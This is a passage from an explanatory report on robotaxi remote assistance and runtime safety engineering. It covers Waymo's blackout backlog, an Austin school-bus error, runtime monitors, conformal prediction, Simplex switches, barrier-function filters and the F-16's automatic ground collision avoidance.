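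Staffing based on averages works well when cars run into trouble independently of each other. At 5,900 requests an hour, about 98 arrive in an average minute. If the requests are independent, the number per minute follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average, or about 10. The team can answer 140 a minute, which is more than four standard deviations above the average, and chance alone would almost never produce that many requests. Larger fleets are even easier to staff this way because random peaks are smaller relative to the average.

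This calculation assumes that cars request help independently, which is no longer true in a blackout. Hundreds of cars reach dark traffic signals in the same hour and send the same request. Doubling both the fleet and the staff does not help, because twice as many cars then send requests. To keep up with 14,200 requests an hour, the company in the example would need 119 agents, nearly 50 more than it normally employs on a shift. It could keep reserve agents on call, but they would have to start work before the queue forms.

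The alternative is to reduce demand. Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and, if necessary, calls in more staff and makes fewer robotaxis available. Limiting the number of available cars keeps new trips from adding to the load, but staff must still answer requests from cars already on the road. In San Francisco, Waymo stopped its service about 55 minutes after requests surged, and complaints peaked after it did so.

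### Waymo's fixes and the Fourth of July

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they request fewer confirmations. The second fix matters more because it removes most of the need for extra agents during a blackout. With it, Waymo has also in effect decided that the cars can handle more dark junctions without a person's approval, and mistakes at a junction can be worse than delays.

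City supervisors questioned Waymo about the blackout at a hearing on 2 March. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response, accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps", according to KQED. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that Cooper, when asked about the hotline and the delays, conceded that "we did not perform well" and said Waymo would now keep a line open during large events. The company had also improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but Cooper could not say how many people it had hired for this.

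According to a summary of the hearing by the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo described a new system for prioritizing urgent problems but would not say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Cooper also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into the cars' software, as the fire and emergency departments had requested. Supervisors had reason to press Waymo because a state law would require companies, from July, to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

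Four months later, on 4 July 2026, large crowds came to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). In a letter to the state's transport secretary, the mayor wrote that automated vehicles had also got stuck in traffic lanes and trapped city shuttle buses. Some of the cars ran out of power and had to wait for a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

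Waymo was only one cause of the congestion. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, also pointed to the number of private cars, and the letter that blamed Waymo's obstructions came from a competitor. The accounts don't establish whether the cars were waiting for remote assistance, physically boxed in, or both, so we can't conclude from that evening that the blackout fix failed. But preparing for the last emergency has limits, since marking a region as blacked out doesn't help a car surrounded by pedestrians and traffic. Waymo said it had successfully supported other large events, including World Cup matches.

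Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that Waymo cars sometimes travel in a long line, and if the first one does not know what to do, the rest "turn into paperweights" behind it. One unanswered request for help can then block a road, even when the agents have spare capacity.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Prompt answers help only if they are correct. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Federal investigators at the NTSB described what happened next in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

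The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the agent had answered, and none of the vehicles crashed.

The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain this mistake. A slow connection is also unlikely to explain it, because Waymo's median delay from American centres is 150 milliseconds and the stop arms were still extended when the car set off. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The agent may have misread the video or the question, or answered too quickly. Waymo rates its agents on both correctness and handling time, which can conflict because a team can clear a queue faster by spending less time on each scene.

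The car's ability to reject bad advice did not help in Austin. This safeguard works best when an agent suggests a path, because the software can check the path against its sensors and reject one that would hit a cyclist. In Austin, the agent was answering a question about whether the bus's signals were active, and the software needed that same fact to recognise that the answer was wrong. Waymo could have programmed the car to stay stopped if its software still estimated that the signals were probably active, or to send the question to a second agent. Either rule would cause more delay, and the second would add requests to the queue. One error does not show that human agents make the cars less safe overall, and Waymo has not published how often its agents are right. But without the agent's answer, this car would have stayed stopped for at least a little longer.

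### Where may a car wait?

Smith's main objection is to where the cars waited during the blackout. An automated vehicle that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. SAE International, the engineering body whose levels of automation the industry uses, sets no minimum standard for how safe that stop has to be. Smith has campaigned for four years to add one.

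Without a minimum standard, a company can treat almost any stop as a safe outcome. Smith argues that a car's classification should depend on what it does while it waits for advice. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a genuine minimal risk condition, it belongs in level 4, where the system needs no person to rescue it. If it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, level 3 would arguably be more accurate, because at that level the system may rely on a person to take over. On this view, some of the cars in San Francisco were labeled as more independent than they were.

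The companies say their systems remain safe when nobody answers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says an unanswered truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the agents. But in a backlog the cars are still connected, and according to Waymo's own filing, some stayed at dark junctions because they were waiting for a reply. Stopping kept the car from entering the junction at the wrong moment, but it delayed the people in the ambulance behind it.

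Waymo argues that advice given only on request can keep up with a growing fleet. Agents spend no time watching cars that are driving normally, and a short exchange frees them for the next request. Waymo also says that improvements to its software have materially reduced the number of requests per mile, so staffing does not need to grow as fast as mileage. This is plausible, and the ratio of 43 cars per agent is hard to explain otherwise. Motional's data offer some support. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% by 2026, but these are shares of requests and don't show whether the total fell.

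If Waymo reaches its planned 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, it would need about 470 agents on ordinary days to keep February's ratio, and fewer if the cars improve. A rare event that left every car in a city needing help would still cause a surge in requests, which could be larger with more cars. San Francisco has therefore asked state regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with the city, and data on where cars stop and for how long.

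The number of agents would matter less if the minimal risk condition required a car to leave the traffic lane, since the car could then wait 20 minutes without blocking anyone. But on a street that is already full, hundreds of cars trying to pull over may find no free kerb, so a company would have to start clearing them while the traffic was still moving.

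## How can a running system be checked for danger?

Remote assistants see only the problems that a car's software reports. Engineers add a runtime monitor to catch some of the unreported ones. This component checks a running system against stated conditions and reports violations. Because the monitor is a program, it can examine every command on every machine.

### How a runtime monitor works

Engineers first choose signals that the machine can measure, such as its speed and its distance from the nearest person, and state a property that those signals should always satisfy. A monitor checks the property as new data arrive, usually many times a second, and raises an alarm if the property doesn't hold. The alarm may alert a person or transfer control to a backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a backup system on F-16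 fighters that pulls the aircraft out of a dive shortly before it would hit the ground.

Testing before release examines a sample of the situations a machine might meet. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. They warn that a company relying on road tests alone would need a large fleet and many years to show that such a system is reasonably safe.

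A mathematical proof can cover every situation, but only within the model of the world the engineers wrote down. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) adds that proof methods scale badly to large neural networks, and that engineers struggle to specify what such a network should do.

A monitor examines only the run in progress, including any situations that nobody tested or modelled. This is a much smaller task than checking every possible run. But Zheng and colleagues point out that some properties depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, and that others take too long to compute. For example, no monitor can directly check that the tyres will grip in the next bend.

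### A rule for a warehouse robot

Safety rules for moving machines usually involve time. Suppose a warehouse robot has to obey this one: whenever a person is within two metres, speed falls below 0.5 metres per second within 0.3 seconds. Signal temporal logic is a notation for such rules. It adds terms like "always" and "eventually, within this interval" to ordinary logic:

always (if distance ≤ 2 m, then eventually, within 0.3 s, speed < 0.5 m/s)

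The logic also provides a robustness score, which measures how far the data are from violating the rule. The score is positive if the robot obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) sets out the calculation. The score for each basic condition is its margin from the limit. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score over time, and "eventually" takes the largest within its interval.

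The robot obeys the rule if nobody is near or if it slows down in time, so the if-then statement works as an "or". At each moment:

score = the larger of (distance − 2) and (0.5 − lowest speed in the next 0.3 s)

In the invented trace below, a person walks towards the robot, which brakes to 0.3 metres per second and stays at that speed.

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
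| 0.0 | 2.35 | 1.2 | +0.35 |
| 0.1 | 2.15 | 1.2 | +0.15 |
| 0.2 | 1.95 | 1.1 | +0.10 |
| 0.3 | 1.80 | 0.9 | +0.20 |
| 0.4 | 1.70 | 0.6 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.4 | +0.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.60 | 0.3 | +0.20 |

The score for the whole trace is its lowest value, +0.10. The person first came within two metres at 0.2 seconds, which gave the robot until 0.5 seconds to slow down, and by then it was only 0.1 metres per second below the limit. If it had braked a tenth of a second later, its speed at 0.5 seconds would have been 0.6 metres per second. The score would then have been −0.05, because the robot would have obeyed the rule only if the person had been five centimetres further away.

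If the first run had only been marked as a pass, engineers would not have seen how close it came to failing. But the score combines metres with metres per second, so engineers have to decide how to weight one against the other.

The monitor also cannot detect that the robot has failed to slow down until the 0.3 seconds are over. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot travels 36 centimetres in that time. To intervene sooner, engineers would have to monitor a stricter rule, such as one requiring braking to begin within 0.1 seconds.

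This rule also requires numerical values for distance and speed. A camera produces only an image, so a learned detector must first find the person in it. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that such extra modules can be brittle and add their own calibration errors. Engineers therefore monitor the learned components as well.

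### Unfamiliar inputs

A neural network that looks for pedestrians gives an answer for any image, even one unlike its training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, write that developers often make a "closed-world assumption", expecting data in use to follow the same statistical pattern as the training data. If they trained the network only on daytime pictures, the assumption fails at night. Out-of-distribution detection measures how far a new input lies from the training data and rejects those that are too far away.

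This method assumes that the network makes its mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested several monitors on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from the training data. By a strict standard, the software made a mistake on 20.2% of the images.

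The researchers placed three monitors in a row. The first compared the aircraft's position and angle with the approach the software was designed for. The second compared simple properties of the image, such as brightness and saturation, with those of the training images. The third checked whether the network's internal activity differed from its activity during correct detections.

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images that the software misread. False alarms, in which they rejected an image that the software had read correctly, made up 31.1% of the whole set and about three in four rejections. Dario and colleagues conclude that this is still too many for a safety-critical system to operate with.

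Adding light random noise to the images caused the brightness-and-saturation monitor to reject almost all of them, although the software still read 68% correctly. The noise had made the images unfamiliar but not too hard for the software to read. Such a monitor can still be useful if these conditions are rare and stopping the machine is acceptable.

### Sensors that disagree

Comparing sensors avoids the need to define what is familiar. If the camera detects a pedestrian and the radar does not, one of them is wrong. The comparison works best if the sensors fail independently.

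Werling and colleagues give an example of how much independence is worth. A car brakes when at least two of its three sensors (camera, radar and lidar, which scans with a laser) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Allowing for the limited data, the estimated failure rates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors fail together:

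p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

That is about one failure in 91,000 encounters. BMW would need about 100,000 consecutive successful stops to support the same figure by testing the car as a black box.

The failure rate is much higher if the sensors share a weakness. Suppose heavy spray blinds two of them at the same time once in 10,000 encounters. The car then fails about once in 9,000 encounters, ten times as often as before.

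Bad weather can impair several sensors at once. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes injecting sensor faults into Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Rain on both the camera lens and the lidar led to an average of about 39 safety violations, while mist led to almost none. Results like these support the view in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) that engineers should judge spare sensors by the failure conditions they cover, not just by their number.

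Combining sensors can also hide a fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) notes that software that blends data from several sensors may compensate for a faulty one without identifying it. The car then drives normally, but has no spare sensor left if another one fails.

Engineers can also check a system's output for contradictions over time. Dario and colleagues list monitors that detect when an object's label keeps changing or the object vanishes from one frame to the next. In Tempe, such a monitor might have detected the changing labels while there was still time to brake. It would probably also have raised many false alarms on ordinary drives, the problem that had led Uber to suppress braking.

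### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a component's past errors to calculate a range that contains the true value at a stated rate. Suppose engineers compare 99 estimates of the distance to a person with the true distances. They record how much too high each estimate was, using zero for any that was not too high, and find that the 90th smallest error is 0.4 metres. When the component next estimates 2.5 metres, the monitor assumes only that the person is at least 2.1 metres away. Such a bound is correct at least 90% of the time, whatever kind of network made the estimate.

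The guarantee requires "exchangeability", meaning that the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones and could have appeared anywhere among them. Errors recorded in summer give no guarantee for winter. The 90% is also an average over all cases, so the bound may fail more often in the rare situations that matter most.

Hoxha and colleagues, who work at Toyota and ETH Zürich, tested the method on recorded driving data from Waymo. They trained a network on 50,000 scenarios, measured its errors on another 1,066 and tested the monitor on 567 more, each 8.8 seconds long. The network received small overhead images made from the recordings, which are easier to interpret than raw video, and estimated seven quantities related to safety. The monitor subtracted the error margin from the robustness score and labeled the result "safe" if it was positive and "uncertain" otherwise.

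The monitor met its 90% target on every rule, but it was much more useful for some rules than for others. One rule required enough space in front and on both sides for a lane change. The cars always obeyed it, and the better of two versions of the monitor confirmed this 77% of the time. A harder rule held 62% of the time, and the monitor reported "safe" only 32.6% of the time. About one in twelve of those reports was wrong, which the 90% target allows.

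The researchers also tried a stronger guarantee that covers every moment of a scenario at once. It eliminated the false answers on the harder rule, but the monitor then returned "safe" only 4.3% of the time. This was a favourable test because the researchers drew the calibration and test scenarios at random from the same collection, an advantage that a fleet entering a new city does not have.

### False alarms and missed dangers

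Even a very accurate monitor produces many false alarms when it runs on enough machines. Take 10,000 machines that each make ten checks a second, with one false alarm per million checks:

10,000 × 10 × 3,600 = 360 million checks an hour

360 million ÷ 1 million = 360 false alarms an hour

If each machine raises a false alarm about every 28 hours, a fleet of about 10,000 machines raises one every ten seconds. If a person needs 30 seconds to dismiss each alarm, the fleet needs three people working on this full time. If the fleet also has one real emergency an hour, 360 of every 361 alarms are false, and those three people will soon stop expecting a real one. If the alarm triggers hard braking instead, the fleet makes 360 needless emergency stops an hour.

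Engineers can reduce false alarms from momentary glitches by ignoring any alarm that does not persist for several checks. But waiting for three more checks takes 0.3 seconds, and a car at 45 mph travels six metres in that time. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore considers both the average time between false alarms and the delay in detecting a real change.

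A monitor can also miss dangers, and making it more sensitive causes more false alarms. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) measured this trade-off for a monitor designed to detect when lidar software has missed a road user ahead. The monitor examines the software's internal activity over four successive frames. The software missed at least one road user in 918 of the 6,019 test frames. The last column below is calculated from these counts.

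| Frames with a missed road user that the monitor caught | Other frames that set off a false alarm | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

The software missed at least one person or object in 15% of all frames, so an alarm at the most sensitive setting is little more informative than a random guess. Even at the least sensitive setting in the table, a car making ten checks a second would get about two false alarms every second, which is very far from one in a million. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

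Other monitors do better on other tasks. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict when a detector would miss people in everyday photographs, and to ignore harmless unfamiliar features. With the monitor's false-alarm rate at 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. That is a large improvement, but the detector still missed about one in six people in the accepted images.

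Failures of robot arms may be easier to notice, because a failing arm often moves erratically or stops making progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for both signs. The monitor detected over 97% of previously unknown failures in simulated and real tasks.

The right setting for a monitor depends on what its alarms trigger. A false alarm can cause a crash if it stops a car on a motorway, whereas one that slows a warehouse robot wastes only a second or two. *RESCUE* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate robot monitors together with the interventions they trigger.

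### When perception is wrong

A monitor that relies on faulty perception can approve a dangerous act. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 1.2 metres per second and a person is standing 1.6 metres away, but a faulty sensor reports 2.6 metres. The monitor calculates 2.6 − 2 = +0.6, a better score than at any moment of the safe run above. If the detector misses the person completely, the monitor has no distance to check. More generally, Zheng and colleagues write that an error made when software translates sensor data into objects can pass every format check and still invalidate all the reasoning that follows.

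In the Tempe crash, Uber's software placed the pedestrian outside the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. Until then, a monitor that compared the planned path with the software's own list of objects would have detected no problem.

Designers can give the monitor its own sensor, so that a single fault does not mislead both the controller and the monitor. Yatbaz and colleagues note that extra sensors used only for monitoring are not always worth the cost in production vehicles. Radars can also interfere with each other, which was one reason Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking. A second sensor also needs software to interpret its data. For complex vision tasks, Dario and colleagues see no straightforward alternative to neural networks, so the monitor may rely on a network that fails in similar ways to the controller's.

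Conservative bounds take less computation. With the 0.4-metre margin from the earlier example, the robot would slow down whenever a person seemed to be within 2.4 metres. The area in which a person slows the robot would be 44% larger, which could make the robot much less useful in a busy aisle. The margin allows for errors in the measured distance, but it does not help if the detector misses the person entirely.

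Zheng and colleagues also want perception software to report "unknown" when its data are missing, contradictory or too uncertain, so that later components do not treat a guess as a fact. But unknowns can be very common. On the harder rule in the Waymo test, the monitor returned "uncertain" about two-thirds of the time, although the cars were obeying the rule for much of that time.

A person or a machine must then handle each unknown, and people may not keep up, as Waymo found during the San Francisco blackout. To handle an unknown without a person, a machine needs an action that is safe even when it cannot identify what is in front of it, and enough time to carry out that action.

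## How can an unsafe action be stopped in milliseconds?

A computer can replace a dangerous command within milliseconds, but the machine it controls responds much more slowly. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph, takes 3.3 seconds to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. An automatic override therefore has to act early enough for braking to prevent a collision.

Engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance. A trusted component sits between an untrusted controller and the actuators, and blocks, corrects or replaces commands that would lead to harm. It checks what each command would do, regardless of how the controller produced it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety proof whenever the controller changes. This is a big advantage with neural networks, which are hard to prove safe.

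### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, has three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simpler backup controller, which engineers have checked thoroughly, can take over and keep the machine safe. A switch selects which controller commands the actuators. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

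Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, give the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main controller is complex and highly optimised. A secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding when to switch from the complex controller to the backup. Always using the backup would keep the machine safe but lose the performance that justified the complex controller, while switching too late would leave the backup unable to bring the machine back to safety.

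The switch also needs a rule for handing control back. The original design never handed it back, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). Returning control as soon as the danger has passed is risky, because the same controller may immediately repeat its mistake, making the machine switch rapidly between the two controllers. Phan and colleagues suggest simulating the neural controller a short time ahead and returning control only if the simulation triggers no new override.

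### The safe set

A system's safe set contains only the states from which an available action can still avoid harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. The car still obeys the rule "do not touch the wall", but it has left the safe set because no brake can stop it in two feet.

The safe set depends on what the backup can do. Better brakes enlarge it, and a heavier load or a wet road shrinks it. The switch has to check whether the backup could still keep the machine safe after the next command. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) explains that checking only whether the machine's next position is harmless is not enough. A moving machine has inertia, so a violation can become unavoidable several steps before it happens.

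For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the calculation is short. The braking distance is the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration:

20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres

If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, the car travels another 2 metres before it starts to slow, so the backup must act by the time the obstacle is 35.3 metres away. If the backup acted only at 10 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at 17.4 metres per second.

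A real switch also checks at intervals. At ten checks a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks. The switch must therefore act at the first check where the obstacle is closer than 37.3 metres, because the next check could come too late.

These figures assume that the tyres can slow the vehicle at 6 metres per second squared. The table shows what happens if the road has less grip and the backup still acts at 35.3 metres.

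| Deceleration the road allows (m/s²) | Distance the car really needs (m) | Result if the backup acts at 35.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35.3 | Stops just in time |
| 5 | 42.0 | Hits the obstacle at 8.2 m/s |
| 4 | 52.0 | Hits it at 11.5 m/s |
| 3 | 68.7 | Hits it at 14.1 m/s |
| 2 | 102.0 | Hits it at 16.3 m/s |

Losing a sixth of the grip turns a guaranteed stop into a collision at 18 mph. The switch and the backup work as designed in every row. The proof that the car will stop is also still valid, but only for a road with more grip than the real one.

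Measurement errors cause similar problems. If the car is travelling at 22 metres per second when its sensor reports 20, it needs 42.5 metres to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

Engineers can protect the guarantee by giving the model a range of values instead of a single one. The switch calculates every state the machine might reach, given the worst grip and the largest measurement error in the range, and acts unless all of them are safe. The guarantee holds as long as the real values stay within the range. A car designed for braking at 3 to 6 metres per second squared would stop safely in four of the five rows, but it would have to keep almost twice the distance on a dry road.

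### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the whole command, while a safety filter changes it only as much as needed to keep the system safe. If the controller commands gentle acceleration but the situation allows only a steady speed, the filter holds the speed steady and leaves the rest of the command unchanged.

Many filters use a control barrier function. Engineers define a safety margin, h, that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter then accepts only commands that satisfy

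rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. In words, the margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but the smaller it gets, the more slowly it may shrink. At zero it may not shrink at all, so a machine that starts inside the safe set never leaves it. Among the commands that pass, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller wanted.

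If we ignore the 0.1-second delay in the braking example, the margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. Suppose α(h) = h, so the margin may shrink at a rate per second no greater than its current size. At a steady 20 metres per second, the car loses 20 metres of margin every second. When 10 metres of margin remain, the filter must halve that rate by braking at 3 metres per second squared. The table compares the filter with a Simplex switch when the controller commands a constant speed. Each row assumes the car is still travelling at 20 metres per second.

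| Distance to obstacle (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest acceleration the filter allows (m/s²) | Filter's command | Simplex command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63.3 | 30 | +3 | Hold speed | Hold speed |
| 53.3 | 20 | 0 | Hold speed | Hold speed |
| 43.3 | 10 | −3 | Brake at 3 | Hold speed |
| 33.3 | 0 | −6 | Brake at 6 | Brake at 6 |

The filter intervenes earlier and builds up gradually, while the switch doesn't intervene until the last moment and then brakes at full strength. Hobbs and colleagues note that abrupt switching can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. A filter avoids this, but it needs more computation and tends to be slightly more conservative. Engineers can make it intervene later by choosing a steeper α, but this makes its response harsher.

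Unlike a switch, a filter can fail because no command satisfies its condition. In the example, full braking always satisfies it. But if engineers add a second condition to protect the car from a lorry close behind, the two may conflict, leaving no command that satisfies both. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend having a backup controller even when a system uses a filter.

The Robotarium is a laboratory where outsiders can run their own programs on a group of small robots over the internet. Its staff cannot verify every program, so they use a barrier-function filter, which changes a program's commands only when robots would otherwise collide.

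Some decisions are choices from a list rather than amounts of braking or steering. A lift can open its doors or start moving, and a robot can enter one aisle or another. A shield removes or replaces any choice that could lead to a state with no safe way out. Like a Simplex switch, it has to look ahead, because entering an aisle may be harmless in itself but unsafe if the only exit is blocked.

Developers also use shields to keep a machine safe while it learns, but a controller that never experiences the consequences of its mistakes may come to depend on the shield, so removing it after training could be dangerous. Phan and colleagues trained neural controllers in simulation to balance an upright pendulum. Some controllers had every command that would have made recovery impossible replaced by a filter, and learned from the replacements. Others received a penalty for the bad commands they proposed.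 When tested from 1,000 starting positions, the controllers that had learned from replacements proposed an unrecoverable command in every run, while those that had received penalties never did.

### Ground avoidance on the F-16

Fighter aircraft provide the best evidence from real use. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has flown on American F-16s since 2014. The controller it overrides is usually a human pilot.

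In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. As the third call went out, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the student's aircraft level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognized the danger and known what to do, but could not control the student's aircraft.

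The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up at 5g, five times the force of gravity, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre and returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. A single fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify than the best escape calculated for each situation, and pilots trust it because they are trained to do the same thing themselves.

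The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second that it avoid interfering, and their third that it prevent collisions. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's fighter command, likewise writes that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. It does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. These exceptions leave the aircraft unprotected in some situations where it could still hit the ground, such as landing.

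The ranking reflects the fact that pilots would not tolerate false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, leaving them with no protection. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on their responses, engineers decided that an automatic recovery counts as a nuisance if it begins 1.5 seconds or more before the last moment when a pull-up could still avoid the ground. Once less than 1.5 seconds remained, an alert pilot would already have acted. Pilots can also choose a setting with smaller safety buffers for low flying, which gives them less protection.

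*Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Popular Science describes two of the pilots, who lost consciousness over Nevada. The system took over at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

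These cases are persuasive because an unconscious pilot could hardly have saved the aircraft alone. But they don't establish a success rate, because neither page includes figures for how often the system failed or pulled up needlessly. AFRL also estimates that flying an intact aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, though the 98% is an estimate of its capability rather than a count of crashes prevented.

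Even a successful override can take years to reach every aircraft that could use it. The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, but the US Navy is only now about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Lockheed Martin is to supply it for Israel's F-16s, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026). After an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan pressed the US Air Force to speed up installation on Taiwan's F-16s. Taiwan and the US have been testing new flight-control software since July, the newspaper 自由時報 reported in *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

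Avoiding a collision is harder for a car than for an F-16. Engineers can map mountains in advance, and the aircraft can usually climb into empty sky to avoid one. A car has to detect pedestrians as it drives, and swerving around one could hit a cyclist.

### Can the backup be untrusted too?

For some machines, engineers cannot prove that any backup controller is safe. Mehmood and colleagues designed a version of Simplex that does not need such a proof. In each cycle, the main controller proposes a command, and the backup controller proposes a plan that begins with this command and ends in a state that stays safe indefinitely. A trusted module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan that passed.

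The machine therefore always has a checked plan to fall back on, however bad the new proposals are. It remains safe as long as it starts with a safe plan and the module never accepts an unsafe one.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s that started around a circle and flew towards the opposite side, so their paths crossed in the middle. The backup used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which engineers had mainly analysed with two aircraft at a time. The trusted module required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

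| Aircraft | Closest approach with the neural networks alone | Closest approach with the trusted module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The networks kept four aircraft from colliding by sending them on long detours. The trusted module allowed much more direct routes because it intervened only when a plan would have broken the limit. When there were 15 aircraft, they circled as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to.

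The closest any two of the 15 aircraft came was half a foot more than the minimum allowed distance. That margin is enough in a simulation, but real aircraft in gusty air would need a larger one. The researchers added sensor error and disturbances only to a simpler test with robots moving in two dimensions, where the extra calculation took about two milliseconds. They acknowledge that the method depends on an accurate model.

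Computing time may be another obstacle. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the controllers chose a new command every two seconds. If the same laptop simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could simulate each one only about seven seconds ahead before the next command was due. The aircraft would need faster software or several computers working together.

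### Tests on real machines

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes two physical machines controlled by neural networks. In both, a program called a hypervisor divided a single computer chip into two isolated parts. One part ran the neural network, while the other ran the monitor and the backup and had sole control of the motors.

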